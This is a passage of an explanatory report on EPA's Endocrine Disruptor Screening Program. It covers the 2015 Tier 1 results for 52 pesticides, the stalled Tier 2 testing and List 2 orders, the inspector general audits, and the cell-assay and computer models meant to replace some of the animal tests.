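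In the first review, EPA's Health Effects Division reviewed nine tests per chemical and its Environmental Fate and Effects Division reviewed the fish and amphibian tests. Together they wrote 504 data evaluation records, each a formal review of a study. One committee then compared the same test across chemicals to check that reviewers had interpreted similar results in the same way. A second committee checked the weight-of-evidence assessments for the same consistency. The final round of checks led EPA to reconsider its recommendations on two chemicals.

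The index in EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Screening Determinations* (2015) lists an 82-page assessment of the insecticide chlorpyrifos and 289 pages of supporting study reviews.

By the dates Cowles and Dix give, EPA spent 22 months reviewing the test data, 14 months writing the assessments and 6 months revising them. The total of 42 months, well over the two years companies originally had to run the tests, works out to about 15 chemicals a year. Laboratories were therefore not the only constraint on Tier 1, although a second batch might have gone faster because EPA spent some of that time developing a method it could reuse.

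### The June 2015 results

EPA released its conclusions on June 30, 2015. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* sorts the 52 chemicals into three groups:

| Conclusion | Chemicals | Share of the 52 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of potential interaction with any of the three hormone systems | 20 | 38% |
| Potential interaction, but enough data already to conclude that the chemical does not pose a risk | 14 | 27% |
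| Potential interaction, Tier 2 recommended | 18 | 35% |

The middle group shows how much the decision depended on information from outside the battery. Tier 1 and the other data pointed to a potential interaction for 32 chemicals, or 62 percent, but EPA required no further tests for 14 of them. For human health, it reasoned that these chemicals harmed the nerves, the liver, development or reproduction at doses considerably lower than the doses that affected hormones in Tier 1, so limits based on those harms would be strict enough. For wildlife, it already had concentrations known to cause no effect, or studies similar to Tier 2.

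This is a practical argument about exposure limits, and it leaves open whether the 14 chemicals are endocrine disruptors. It also depends on the dose at which Tier 1 detected the hormonal effect. The battery does not test mammalian fetuses, which could in principle respond to a lower dose than the young rats in the pubertal tests, and most of the existing two-generation studies predated EPA's 1998 protocol. The spacing of test doses also matters, because the true threshold may lie between two of them. EPA's *EDSP Tier 1 Assays* (2015), a paper on using these results in risk assessment, discusses the spacing of test concentrations and the relevance of the effects measured.

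All 18 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2 showed potential interaction with the thyroid system, 17 with the androgen system and 14 with the estrogen system. At least 13 must therefore have shown potential interaction with all three.

### Which studies EPA recommended

EPA did not ask for a new study of every interaction it found. It recommended one or more of four studies for each chemical:

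| Tier 2 study | Main question | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Medaka extended one-generation reproduction test | Estrogen or androgen effects in fish | Carbaryl, cypermethrin, dichlobenil, flutolanil, folpet, iprodione, linuron, metalaxyl, myclobutanil, o-phenylphenol, PCNB, propiconazole, tebuconazole |
| Larval amphibian growth and development assay | Thyroid effects in amphibians | Chlorothalonil, DCPA, linuron, metribuzin, propargite |
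| Comparative thyroid assay | Thyroid effects in mammals, for human health | DCPA, dimethoate, linuron, metribuzin |
| Special study in adult males | Androgen effects, for human health | Cypermethrin |

The medaka and amphibian tests add up to 18 wildlife studies on 17 chemicals, because linuron needed both tests. The other two rows add five human-health studies, for a total of 23. The EPA Office of Inspector General also counted 23 studies across 18 pesticides, so its figure includes both human-health and wildlife studies. Thirteen chemicals needed only wildlife studies, four needed both kinds, and one needed only a human-health study.

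That one chemical was the insecticide dimethoate, according to EPA's table, but EPA's 2021 reply to the Inspector General named the herbicide DCPA as the chemical with no wildlife recommendation. The table lists an amphibian study for DCPA, so the reply was probably a mistake. The slides of Cowles and Dix also differ, listing 12 medaka studies and 6 amphibian studies. By August 2015 the figures were 13 and 5, as Chemical Processing's *EPA Continues Chemical Screening Tests* (2015) reported. Both sets of figures total 18 wildlife studies.

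Only six chemicals in the table have a thyroid study, although all 18 showed potential interaction with the thyroid system. EPA may have considered its existing thyroid data sufficient for the other 12, but it gives no reason on its summary page.

Of the five human-health studies, four were about the thyroid and one was about androgens. None was about estrogen, the only hormone that Congress had required EPA to cover. The recommendations for Tier 2 therefore came entirely from the hormone systems and wildlife that EPA had added to the program in 1998. If the program had covered only human health, EPA would have recommended Tier 2 testing for 5 of the 52 chemicals, or about 10 percent.

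### One chemical escalated and one cleared

DCPA, a herbicide also known as chlorthal-dimethyl, went through the process without complications. EPA sent one order, to AMVAC Chemical Corporation, which agreed to run all 11 tests and asked for no waivers. EPA's status table shows no extension.

EPA then recommended two studies of the thyroid and none of reproduction. It reserved the comparative thyroid assay for chemicals that had shown a thyroid interaction in mammals, and the amphibian study for those that had shown one in wildlife. It must therefore have based its recommendations on the battery's three thyroid tests (the two pubertal tests in rats and the amphibian metamorphosis test), along with any existing studies that had similar results.

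EPA concluded that chlorpyrifos, by contrast, needed no Tier 2 data. A consortium that included Dow AgroSciences had agreed to run nine new tests and had cited existing studies in place of the two pubertal tests.

To clear a chemical this way, reviewers must find no convincing pattern in any of the three systems, so no single test decides the outcome. Juberg, Gehen and colleagues (2013) published their own weight-of-evidence evaluation, *Chlorpyrifos*, two years before EPA's. They concluded that chlorpyrifos had no endocrine activity at doses that inhibited cholinesterase. Chlorpyrifos kills insects by inhibiting this enzyme, which nerves need to work properly.

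At least one co-author, Sue Marty, worked for the Dow Chemical Company, so the paper is not an independent check on the consortium's data. EPA reached its decision through its own review.

### What an escalation rate of 35 percent means

Although EPA chose List 1 by exposure alone, it found that about one chemical in three needed the more expensive Tier 2 testing. At that rate, the program needs a large second tier, with capacity for about one long study or set of studies for every three chemicals screened. If EPA made 15 screening decisions a year, about five new chemicals would enter Tier 2 annually.

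The 52 chemicals were not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the 1,315 pesticides that EPA counted in 2020. Applying it to them would give about 455 candidates for Tier 2. Even with a random sample of 52, the standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 23 to 48 percent, or from roughly 300 to 630 pesticides.

The lack of random sampling is a more serious problem than the small number of chemicals. The 52 chemicals were pesticides with wide exposure, and many had been on the market for decades. Regulators had a lot of data on such chemicals, which EPA used to clear 14 of them. With less information, EPA might have had to send closer to 62 percent of the list to Tier 2.

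The rate also depends on the types of chemical in the sample. The 52 assessed chemicals included eight organophosphates, a family of pesticides that act on the nervous system, and EPA escalated only dimethoate. It escalated three of the four triazole fungicides (myclobutanil, propiconazole and tebuconazole) but not triadimefon. A list with more triazoles and fewer organophosphates could easily have had a much higher rate. Only two of the 52 were inert ingredients, too few to estimate a rate for that group.

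Withdrawals may also have changed the rate. Fifteen of the original 67 chemicals were withdrawn before EPA assessed them. The rate would have been 49 percent if EPA had escalated all 15 and 27 percent if it had escalated none.

### How well the battery performed

The laboratories handled the new tests better than EPA had feared. EPA reviewers judged only three studies unacceptable, one fish test and two pubertal tests. This suggests competent work, but a well-run test can still produce a wrong result for a chemical.

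The clearest figures on accuracy are for the estrogen receptor binding test, whose validation EPA had waited for. Cowles and Dix compared Tier 1 results with the expected outcomes for reference chemicals with known effects on the estrogen receptor. Of the 23 chemicals with binding results, 35 percent, or about eight, did not match. Both were EPA officials arguing for replacing some Tier 1 tests with computer models, so they had a reason to point out the test's weaknesses. The battery also has two tests that detect activation of the estrogen receptor, and reviewers would not normally base a decision on binding alone.

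The List 1 results are weak evidence of whether the battery can detect chemicals that act on the estrogen receptor, because Cowles and Dix found very low activity or none among the chemicals on the list. A test that gave a negative result for every chemical would have looked almost as accurate on this list as a good test.

The balance of the battery has also drawn criticism. *Screening chemicals for estrogen receptor bioactivity using a computational model* (Browne 2015), an EPA study, described the tests as weighted toward interactions with the estrogen receptor. That emphasis seems misplaced given the List 1 results, since EPA found more potential thyroid interactions than estrogen interactions among the 18 escalated chemicals. But it followed from the law, in which Congress had asked specifically about estrogen.

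The most important measures of a screen are how many of its positive results are false and how many active chemicals it misses. EPA needed Tier 2 results to estimate the number of false positives. By mid-2021, however, it had ordered no wildlife studies and had instead begun to re-evaluate the Tier 1 data for the 17 chemicals with wildlife recommendations. It still wanted human-health data on only two chemicals, and those data had not arrived. Estimating how many active chemicals Tier 1 missed would require Tier 2 studies on some of the chemicals it had cleared, but EPA's 2015 recommendations included none.

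## Why Tier 2 tests and the second batch did not follow

After EPA published its Tier 1 conclusions in June 2015, it still had to get Tier 2 studies on the 18 chemicals it had escalated and start Tier 1 screening of List 2, a second batch of 109 chemicals named in 2013. By mid-2021 EPA had received none of the recommended Tier 2 studies and had sent no orders for List 2. The best evidence on what went wrong comes from the EPA Office of Inspector General, whose evaluators interviewed the program's staff and managers and examined internal documents between December 2020 and June 2021.

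### The 23 recommended studies

The scientists who had reviewed the Tier 1 data made the June 2015 recommendations, but they could not send orders. Only the leaders of the Office of Chemical Safety and Pollution Prevention, which contains the pesticide office, could decide to send them, and they did not do so.

| Kind of study | Recommended in 2015 | Status in mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 18 studies on 17 chemicals | EPA had ordered none and was reconsidering whether it needed any |
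| Human health | 5 studies on 5 chemicals | EPA had dropped 3 and was waiting for companies' data on the other 2 |

The auditor's report gives two different counts of Tier 2 orders. A summary table lists none, but according to the text, EPA had ordered human-health studies on two pesticides by early 2021. The text is more likely to be right because it is more specific and fits the finding that EPA was waiting for manufacturers to submit human-health data on two pesticides. Both counts could be correct if EPA had demanded those data under the pesticide law instead of through an EDSP test order, but the auditor did not explain the difference.

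By either count, EPA had ordered none of the wildlife studies and at most two of the human-health studies. The backlog fell from 23 studies to 20 in six years only because EPA withdrew three of its recommendations.

### The re-evaluation of the Tier 1 data

At some point after 2015, the leaders of EPA's chemical safety office set aside the 2011 weight-of-evidence guidance and had staff re-evaluate the same Tier 1 data with a different approach. A program manager told the EPA Office of Inspector General that, unlike the 2011 guidance, this approach had not gone through public comment or review by the Scientific Advisory Panel. In a draft, EPA proposed that none of the 17 chemicals needed the wildlife studies recommended earlier. The re-evaluation was still unfinished in June 2021.

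If EPA had adopted the draft, the number of chemicals with a Tier 2 study still due would have fallen from 18 to 2, or from 35 percent to about 4 percent of the chemicals screened. The laboratories had produced no new Tier 1 results in the meantime.

The auditor objected that EPA changed its criteria after seeing the data. EPA had followed the auditor's 2011 advice to settle the criteria before the data came in, but it changed them after it had also reached its own conclusions. By then it could see which chemicals a new rule would clear, so outsiders could not tell whether the staff had acted in good faith.

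The choice of chemicals was a separate problem. EPA applied the new approach only to the 17 chemicals with wildlife recommendations and left the other 35 alone. (The auditor described all 35 as chemicals with no Tier 2 recommendation, but one of them had a recommendation for a human-health study, so EPA had cleared 34.)

Suppose reviewers screen 30 chemicals, flag 10 and clear 20. A second team reviews the same data using a method that is equally strict overall, but disagrees with the first team about one chemical in five.

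| What the second team rechecks | Flagged chemicals it clears | Cleared chemicals it flags | Final number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 flagged chemicals | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| All 30 chemicals | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The second team uses the same method in both rows, but the count falls in one and rises in the other. When a team rechecks only the 10 flagged chemicals, the final count can stay at 10 or fall, but it cannot rise, because nobody rechecks the 20 that the first team might have missed. A lower count therefore doesn't show that the first team flagged too many.

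EPA's draft cleared all 17 chemicals, whereas disagreement on one chemical in five, as in the example, would have cleared only three or four. The new approach must have required considerably more evidence of a hormonal effect to trigger a wildlife study. It may have been better science, since reviewers in 2015 had to interpret some very ambiguous fish results, but nobody outside EPA could judge that without seeing the method.

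If EPA thought the 2011 method had misclassified the 17 chemicals it flagged, the agency also had reason to doubt the results for the chemicals it cleared. Rechecking a sample of the cleared chemicals would have shown whether the new approach would flag any of them. There is a reasonable argument for rechecking positives first, since only positives lead to expensive studies and Tier 2 itself rechecks positives. But Tier 2 adds new data from longer studies, while the re-evaluation applied a new rule to old data.

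### List 2

Before the first batch was finished, the House Appropriations Committee tried to set a pace for the second. In its report on EPA's fiscal year 2010 budget, the committee directed the agency to publish another list by October 30, 2010, and to issue 25 test orders a year from that list, starting in fiscal year 2011. EPA published List 2 on June 14, 2013, more than two and a half years late. It contained 41 pesticides and 68 other chemicals that EPA had identified under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

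At the time, EPA evidently meant to go ahead. In a notice published the same day, EPA (2013) described the "planned issuance" of Tier 1 orders for List 2 and estimated the paperwork, a step required before OMB would let it demand the data. It expected about 1,000 companies to respond, with a combined burden of 296,820 hours and about $21 million a year. It was also building an electronic system to replace paper submissions.

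A congressional committee report directed EPA to issue 25 orders a year, but EPA had issued none by February 2021. The report did not have the force of a statute. If one order covers one chemical, as in the auditor's count of 52 orders for List 1, EPA could have finished the second list in less than five years at that pace. If each letter to a company counts as an order, 25 a year would have covered fewer than three chemicals, because EPA expected about nine respondents for each chemical.

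EPA had some reasons to hold back. It had always planned to use List 1 to evaluate the battery before making it routine, and it did not finish List 1 until June 2015. It had reviewed those results at about 15 chemicals a year, so 25 new orders a year would have produced data faster than it had been reviewing it. At about $1 million per chemical, the full battery for List 2 would have cost companies around $109 million before any savings from existing studies.

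By then EPA hoped to replace part of that battery. In 2012 it began a multiyear move toward automated cell tests and computer models, and in 2015 it announced plans to accept them in place of some Tier 1 tests. Ordering 109 sets of tests that might soon be obsolete would have been hard to defend. In its reply to the 2021 audit, the agency said it had spent the past decade on the new methods because the List 1 data had taken so much time and money, and so many animals, to produce.

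But waiting for a better test means having no results from either test in the meantime. According to Maffini and Vandenberg's *Failure to Launch* (2022), a critical history of the program, the auditor warned EPA in 2011 to plan for using its existing validated tests until it had validated the new ones. Eight years after publishing List 2, EPA had neither screened the chemicals on it nor explained publicly why it no longer needed to.

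List 2 was easier to postpone because 68 of its 109 chemicals were drinking-water chemicals, which EPA tested at its own discretion. In 2021 EPA decided to deal first with pesticide chemicals, which the law required it to test, and to leave the drinking-water chemicals until later.

The EPA Office of Inspector General counted about 890 registered pesticides in 1999 and 1,315 in 2020, an increase of roughly 20 a year. EPA screened 52 chemicals over the same period. The office suggested that EPA make the Tier 1 tests a standard requirement for registration, so that every new pesticide would come with endocrine data and EPA would have to work through only the older ones.

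### What caused the delays

The most serious explanation came from staff and managers in the pesticide office, who blamed a lack of support and direction from previous leaders of the chemical safety office. When the evaluators asked why those leaders had made no decisions on testing, one employee replied that the leaders had told staff to treat the EDSP as if EPA had eliminated it from the budget. Congress was still funding the program. Other staff also said they were told to work as though it had no money.

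EPA largely confirmed the interview accounts, which might otherwise have reflected only a few people's grievances. In her reply to the draft audit, Michal Freedhoff, who headed the agency's chemical safety office (OCSPP) in 2021, acknowledged "efforts from previous OCSPP leadership to not fully implement the EDSP and its funding". She had an obvious interest in distinguishing herself from her predecessors, but agencies rarely admit in writing that their managers held back a program that Congress had ordered and funded. The auditor did not say when the instruction was given or who gave it, so it may not explain every year of the delay.

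The program was also short of staff. For fiscal year 2021 it had $7.5 million but only about four full-time employees. The office's budget staff said the money could support at least seven, so the shortage was at least partly a choice. Even seven would have been a small team for a program whose first 52 chemicals required 504 formal study reviews, though scientists in other divisions had done much of that work.

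Until October 2020, the pesticide office also shared responsibility for the program with the Office of Science Coordination and Policy. EPA then reorganized and gave the whole program to the pesticide office, partly so that one set of managers would be accountable for it.

The auditor mainly blamed missing management controls, meaning plans, targets and regular checks on progress. It had first raised the problem on May 3, 2011, while List 1 testing was under way. It found that in the 15 years since the law passed, EPA had not determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor. Its six recommendations were that EPA define which chemicals the program covered, publish a method for ranking them, settle its criteria for judging results, set performance measures, publish a management plan covering at least five years, and review progress annually.

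EPA agreed and promised the plan by June 2012. It finalized the Tier 1 criteria in September 2011, as promised. The 2014 version of the plan contained the budget estimate, priorities, performance measures and arrangements for annual reviews that the auditor had asked for.

After that the fixes lapsed. EPA never published another plan. Staff drafted one in 2018 and gave it to the office's leaders in 2019, but nobody finalized it. EPA documented no performance measures after the 2014 plan. None of the staff and managers the evaluators interviewed could produce a document from any annual review. In the re-evaluation, the new approach replaced even the 2011 criteria, which EPA had finalized on time.

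EPA had a plan in 2014, when List 2 was a year old, and still sent no orders, so the dates do not quite support blaming the delays on the missing plan. A plan would not have forced leaders who did not want the program to run it, but it would have made their decision visible. With a published target of 25 List 2 orders a year, EPA would have had to report every year that it had sent none and explain why. Without one, six years passed before an outside audit established how little had happened.

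Outsiders had few other sources of information about the program. EPA published no technical document on it for public comment between 2015 and the 2021 audit, and had not updated most of the program's website since 2017. The agency had also not responded to comments on its 2015 proposal to use computer models.

### The critics' case and EPA's reply

Maricel Maffini, an independent consultant, and Laura Vandenberg of the University of Massachusetts Amherst published the harshest criticism of the program. They argued that Congress had given EPA a strong law, but that the agency repeatedly missed deadlines and, after 25 years, had not identified a single pesticide as an endocrine disruptor or regulated one based on the program's results. They doubted that the program would ever succeed and concluded that its failures continued to put the public at risk.

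Under its own 1998 rule, EPA could not find that any chemical was an endocrine disruptor as long as it completed no Tier 2 tests, however strong the Tier 1 results were.

Maffini and Vandenberg rely mainly on the two audits, so their account is not independent evidence of what happened inside EPA. Some of their details are also doubtful. They date the first test orders to 2011, but EPA sent them in 2009. They also count the two-generation rat study as still unvalidated in 2022, although EPA had reported in 2007 that peer review was complete.

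EPA's best answer is that it also protects against these chemicals outside the EDSP. It reported to Congress in August 2010 that its ordinary pesticide reviews had already led it to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides, about 7 percent, because of endocrine effects. So the lack of EDSP findings does not mean that EPA ignored hormonal harm.

That answer is incomplete. All of those decisions came before the first EDSP test order, so they show what EPA could do without the program, not what it did with the Tier 1 results. They also do not show how many of the other 1,016 pesticides have endocrine effects that the ordinary studies were not designed to detect. Congress asked for a screening program in addition to those reviews.

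In 2021 EPA also disputed the auditor's statement that it had made no meaningful progress toward testing all pesticides. Its reply, which the EPA Office of Inspector General printed with the audit, listed several kinds of work in addition to List 1:

- cell-test data on estrogen and androgen receptors for about 500 pesticide chemicals
- some human-health data of the Tier 2 kind for hundreds of conventional pesticides used on food
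- human-health risk assessments based on endocrine-related effects for more than 100 conventional pesticides
- new cell tests, then just beginning, on a further 250 to 750 active ingredients

The auditor's comparison of 52 test orders with 1,315 pesticides leaves out this substantial body of data because the auditor was counting chemicals that had gone through the program, not information EPA had gathered. A receptor test on cells is a screening result and does not show whether a fish lays fewer eggs. Nothing on the list replaced the 18 wildlife studies, and the receptor data do not cover the thyroid, which all 18 escalated chemicals potentially affected.

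The harm from the delay is difficult to estimate. The auditor cited a 2016 study in *The Lancet* that put the annual cost of endocrine-disrupting pesticides in the United States at $42 billion. That figure covers such pesticides in general and does not show how much of the cost EPA would have prevented by testing the 18 chemicals or List 2, because nobody knows what the tests would have found.

### The lawsuit of 1999

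In August 1999, when the statutory deadline for implementing the program passed, the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and other public health advocates sued EPA. EPA settled the case in 2001 and agreed to new deadlines. Maffini and Vandenberg, drawing on the 2011 audit, report that the agency missed all of them.

| What EPA agreed to do | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
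| Publish the first list of chemicals | December 2002 | EPA published a draft in June 2007 and the final list in April 2009 |
| Validate the Tier 1 tests, except the frog thyroid test | December 2003 | EPA had validated most by 2008 and expected to finish the last in March 2009 |
| Require some Tier 1 tests | December 2003 | EPA sent the first orders in October 2009 |
| Validate the two-generation rat study | December 2004 | EPA reported in 2007 that peer review was complete |
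| Require some Tier 2 tests | December 2004 | EPA had ordered no wildlife tests and at most two human-health tests by early 2021 |
| Validate the other Tier 2 tests | December 2005 | The Scientific Advisory Panel reviewed the wildlife tests in June 2013 |

The suit won commitments from EPA but did not have its intended effect. One reason is that EPA could not lawfully order tests it had not validated, and in 2001 it did not know how long validation would take. In December 2003, it was still working on several of the Tier 1 tests it had promised to have ready.

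The other reason is that Congress set a deadline for implementing the program but none for acting on List 2 or the 17 wildlife chemicals. The plaintiffs could sue because of that deadline, so their settlement dealt with the program's general steps. It required "certain" Tier 2 tests but could not name any chemicals because EPA had not chosen any. Once EPA sent its first orders in 2009, it could argue that it had implemented the program. Environmental and farmworker advocates had to challenge the delay on different grounds when they sued in 2022, in a case that also ended in a settlement.

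### The ten recommendations of 2021

The 2021 audit made ten recommendations, and EPA agreed to act on all of them. In a letter that August to the Environmental Protection Network, an association of former agency staff, EPA (2021) said the recommendations closely aligned with its vision for the program.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the recommendations that remained unimplemented on March 31, 2026. Four of the ten were still on it:

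| Recommendation | Original target | Target as of March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order Tier 1 tests for each List 2 chemical, or explain publicly why EPA no longer needs the data | September 30, 2025 | December 31, 2026 |
| 2. Decide whether to make Tier 1 tests, or approved newer methods, a requirement for pesticide registration | September 30, 2024 | June 30, 2026 |
| 3. Order Tier 2 tests for the 18 List 1 chemicals, or explain publicly why EPA no longer needs the data | September 30, 2024 | September 30, 2026 |
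| 4. Publish the re-evaluation method and the revised wildlife recommendations for comment | December 31, 2023 | June 30, 2026 |

EPA had moved the target dates for these four recommendations a total of 11 times. The longest delay, two and a half years, was for publishing the re-evaluation, which staff had already drafted by June 2021. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) listed the same four recommendations as open on May 31, 2025, so EPA closed none of them in the following ten months.

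Such delays are common at EPA. In May 2025 the agency had 78 open recommendations that it and the auditor had agreed how to address, and more than half of them (43) had already taken at least three years or were going to.

The other six recommendations are no longer listed as unimplemented, which indicates that EPA completed them. They covered a strategic plan, performance measures, annual internal reviews, a response to the 2015 public comments, a procedure for coordinating with other EPA offices, and an updated website. EPA could complete most of these by writing a document, whereas the four that remained open all required it to make decisions about the tests or the chemicals.

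EPA may also complete a recommendation and later drop the practice. After the 2011 audit, it produced a plan and performance measures but abandoned both within a few years. Annual reviews are useful only if EPA holds them every year, even when its leaders would prefer not to.

Closing the first and third recommendations would not necessarily produce any tests. For each chemical, EPA can either order the tests or publish an explanation of why it does not need the data. The auditor had good reason to allow this, since existing studies may already answer the question for some chemicals, and repeating them would waste money and animals. But EPA could clear the whole backlog without commissioning any new studies, so anyone counting completed recommendations would have to separate the chemicals EPA tested from those it excused.

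## Screening faster with cell assays and computer models

EPA took more than five years to get 52 of the about 10,000 chemicals within the program's scope through Tier 1. In a 2016 slide presentation, EPA estimated that screening all of them at that pace could take decades, but at roughly 10 chemicals a year it would take about 1,000 years.

EPA's solution was to automate Tier 1. It published a work plan in 2011 and began the transition in 2012. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EPA's White Paper* (2023), computer models would first help EPA choose which chemicals to screen. Automated cell tests would then replace the slower cell tests in the battery. In the long run, no Tier 1 test would use live animals.

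The new tests are high-throughput assays, which drug companies developed to search for new medicines. A robot puts small amounts of a chemical into a plastic plate with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells, each containing cells or proteins, and a detector measures the response. EPA tests chemicals this way in a program called ToxCast.

### The estrogen receptor model

When estradiol enters a cell, it binds to an estrogen receptor and starts a chain of events that can end with the cell multiplying. The ToxCast pathway model for estrogen combines 18 assays that measure different steps in this chain. Browne and four colleagues, from EPA, the National Toxicology Program and a contractor, describe them as follows:

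| Step | Assays | What the detector measures |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical binds to the receptor | 3 | Radioactive hormone that the chemical displaces |
| Two receptors join to form a pair | 6 | Fluorescence |
| The pair attaches to DNA | 2 | Fluorescence |
| The cell copies a gene into RNA | 2 | Fluorescence |
| The cell makes a protein from that gene | 2 | Fluorescence or bioluminescence |
| Breast cells multiply | 1 | Electrical impedance |
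| The chemical blocks the receptor's response | 2 | Fluorescence or bioluminescence |

Any one of these assays can give a false signal, because a chemical may damage the receptor protein, kill the cells or give off its own light. A chemical that glows, for example, would produce high readings in the fluorescent assays without binding to the receptor. But it would not displace radioactive hormone in the binding assays, so comparing the results of all 18 assays would reveal the error.

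The model makes this comparison by treating each reading as a sum of contributions from possible causes and finding the contributions that minimize the squared differences between predicted and measured readings. In a simplified version with two assays, the binding assay measures real receptor activity, R, and the fluorescent assay measures R + G, where G is the chemical's own glow. If the readings are 0 and 0.6, the best fit is R = 0 and G = 0.6, so the chemical is inactive, whereas averaging the readings would have given it a score of 0.3. If both readings are 0.6, the best fit is R = 0.6 and G = 0.

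To score a chemical, EPA fits a curve to each assay's readings and takes values from it at 14 concentrations between 0.01 and 100 micromolar. The model uses these values to estimate receptor activity at each concentration. The score is the area under the resulting curve, on a scale where 0 means no activity and 1 is roughly the activity of estradiol. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, scores 0.45. The model produces separate scores for agonists, which activate the receptor, and antagonists, which block it.

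Browne counted a score of 0.1 or more as positive and rounded any score below 0.001 down to 0, which counted as negative. Scores in between were inconclusive, because those chemicals were active in only one or two assays and only at the highest concentrations. Of the 1,812 chemicals that EPA scored, 133 were positive as agonists, 276 were inconclusive and 1,403 were negative. Lowering the cutoff for a positive to 0.01 would have added 139 positives, more than doubling the number.

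### How accurate the estrogen model is

Browne tested the agonist scores against chemicals with known results. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of active chemicals that the model detected, and specificity is the share of inactive chemicals that it classified as inactive. Inconclusive scores count as positive.

| Compared with | Chemicals | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
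| Reference chemicals from older cell tests | 40 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Reference chemicals from repeated uterotrophic (rodent uterus) tests | 43 | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| All chemicals with at least one comparable uterotrophic test | 103 | 84% | 89% | 77% |
| List 1 chemicals with Tier 1 results | 49 | 84% | Cannot be calculated | 84% |

The paper reports a specificity of 67 percent in the second row, but the model correctly classified 8 of the 13 inactive chemicals, which is 62 percent. Without the inconclusive chemicals, accuracy rises to 95, 95, 88 and 100 percent.

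The 100 percent figure is weak evidence because none of the 49 List 1 chemicals was clearly positive in the Tier 1 estrogen tests. The two sets of reference chemicals, which include 28 and 30 active chemicals, provide much better evidence.

The model detected every strong, moderate and weak agonist among the cell-test references. It missed two very weak ones, the pesticide dicofol and the plastic softener diethylhexyl phthalate (DEHP). Its score of 0 for DEHP conflicts with the cell tests but agrees with the animal tests, which were negative in both studies. Among the animal-test references, the model missed only octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane, a silicone compound so volatile that some of it may have evaporated from the wells. The model's one clear false positive was kaempferol, a plant compound that also activates the receptor in older cell tests but had no effect on the uterus in three animal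 studies.

The animal studies are also inconsistent. Among chemicals with more than one comparable uterotrophic study, 26 percent had at least one positive and one negative result. In one study, young rats responded to injections of bisphenol A at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, but young rats in another did not respond at 1,000. No model could match both results, so 84 percent agreement with all the animal studies is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

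The older tests had also been validated on fewer chemicals. EPA used 23 for the receptor binding test and 12 for the transcriptional activation test, and the OECD used seven for the uterotrophic test. Browne estimated that traditional validation, in which several laboratories repeat the same test, takes 7 to 10 years even for a simple assay.

The validation also has gaps. Some of the scientists who tested the model had helped build it. Browne did not evaluate the antagonist scores, and the reference set for those scores contained only four active antagonists, according to Nelms, Antonijevic and colleagues (2024), in *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation against existing estrogen receptor high-throughput assay-based activity models*. The evidence that the model detects estrogen blockers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it detects estrogen mimics.

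### The androgen receptor model

The androgen model works the same way. Its first version used 11 assays, covering receptor binding, the recruitment of helper proteins, gene copying and protein production. The model calculates separate scores for activation, blocking and interference, and EPA classifies the chemical by the highest one, again using a cutoff of 0.1.

Researchers had fewer well-studied chemicals on which to test the model. *High-throughput AR dimerization assay identifies androgen disrupting chemicals and metabolites*, a paper on a newer assay, reports that the original validation used 44. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts puts the model's accuracy on reference chemicals at over 95 percent in *ToxCast Continued* (2026), a presentation for its science advisory board.

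EPA later expanded the model to 14 assays. Bever, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing androgen receptor prioritization using high-throughput assay-based activity models*, compared the two versions on 1,817 chemicals. The versions agreed on more than 95 percent of the antagonist results, mostly because both classified the great majority of chemicals as inactive. At least one version classified 257 chemicals as antagonists, but both agreed on only 173 of these, or about two-thirds. The larger version classified 247 chemicals as antagonists and the smaller one 183. Nearly all the extra positives depended on a single new assay, so the choice of assays strongly affects the results for chemicals near the cutoff.

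### Predictions from chemical structure

Unlike ToxCast, structure-based models don't require a sample of each chemical or a laboratory to test it. They assume that chemicals with similar structures tend to behave alike, so a computer can identify features common among active chemicals and search for them in untested ones.

*CERAPP* (Mansouri, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2016) describes an EPA-led project in which 17 research groups built 48 computer models for the estrogen receptor. Most groups trained their models on ToxCast scores for up to 1,677 chemicals. EPA checked the predictions against published laboratory results for about 7,500 chemicals and combined the models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Individual models scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on EPA's accuracy measure. The combined model covered 32,464 chemicals and classified 4,001 of them, or 12 percent, as high-priority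 actives.

A sister project, CoMPARA, did the same for the androgen receptor. According to *Consensus versus Individual QSARs in Classification*, CoMPARA's 25 research groups had to predict results for 55,450 chemicals. The organizers hid the evaluation set among these chemicals, so no group could adjust its model to fit the test. *Review of in silico studies dedicated to the nuclear receptor family* reports an average accuracy of 80 percent for the combined predictions.

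An error rate of one in five is too high to clear a chemical permanently, but it can be acceptable for deciding which chemicals to test first. Models trained on receptor assays also miss the effects that those assays miss, and making more predictions does not correct this.

### What the models replace

In a June 2015 Federal Register notice, EPA listed the models it hoped would eventually replace each of the 11 Tier 1 tests. By 2023 it had alternatives for four of them.

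| Tier 1 test | Model planned in 2015 | Alternative by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | Estrogen | Yes |
| Estrogen receptor transcriptional activation | Estrogen | Yes |
| Uterotrophic | Estrogen | Yes |
| Androgen receptor binding | Androgen | Yes |
| Hershberger | Androgen | No |
| Steroidogenesis | Hormone production | No |
| Aromatase | Hormone production | No |
| Pubertal female | Estrogen, hormone production, thyroid | No |
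| Pubertal male | Androgen, hormone production, thyroid | No |
| Fish short-term reproduction | Estrogen, androgen, hormone production | No |
| Amphibian metamorphosis | Thyroid | No |

The four replaced tests use 41 of the 595 animals in a full battery, or about 7 percent, and are among the quickest. A company would still have to run the 15-month pubertal tests, so testing a chemical that needs the full battery would take as long as before.

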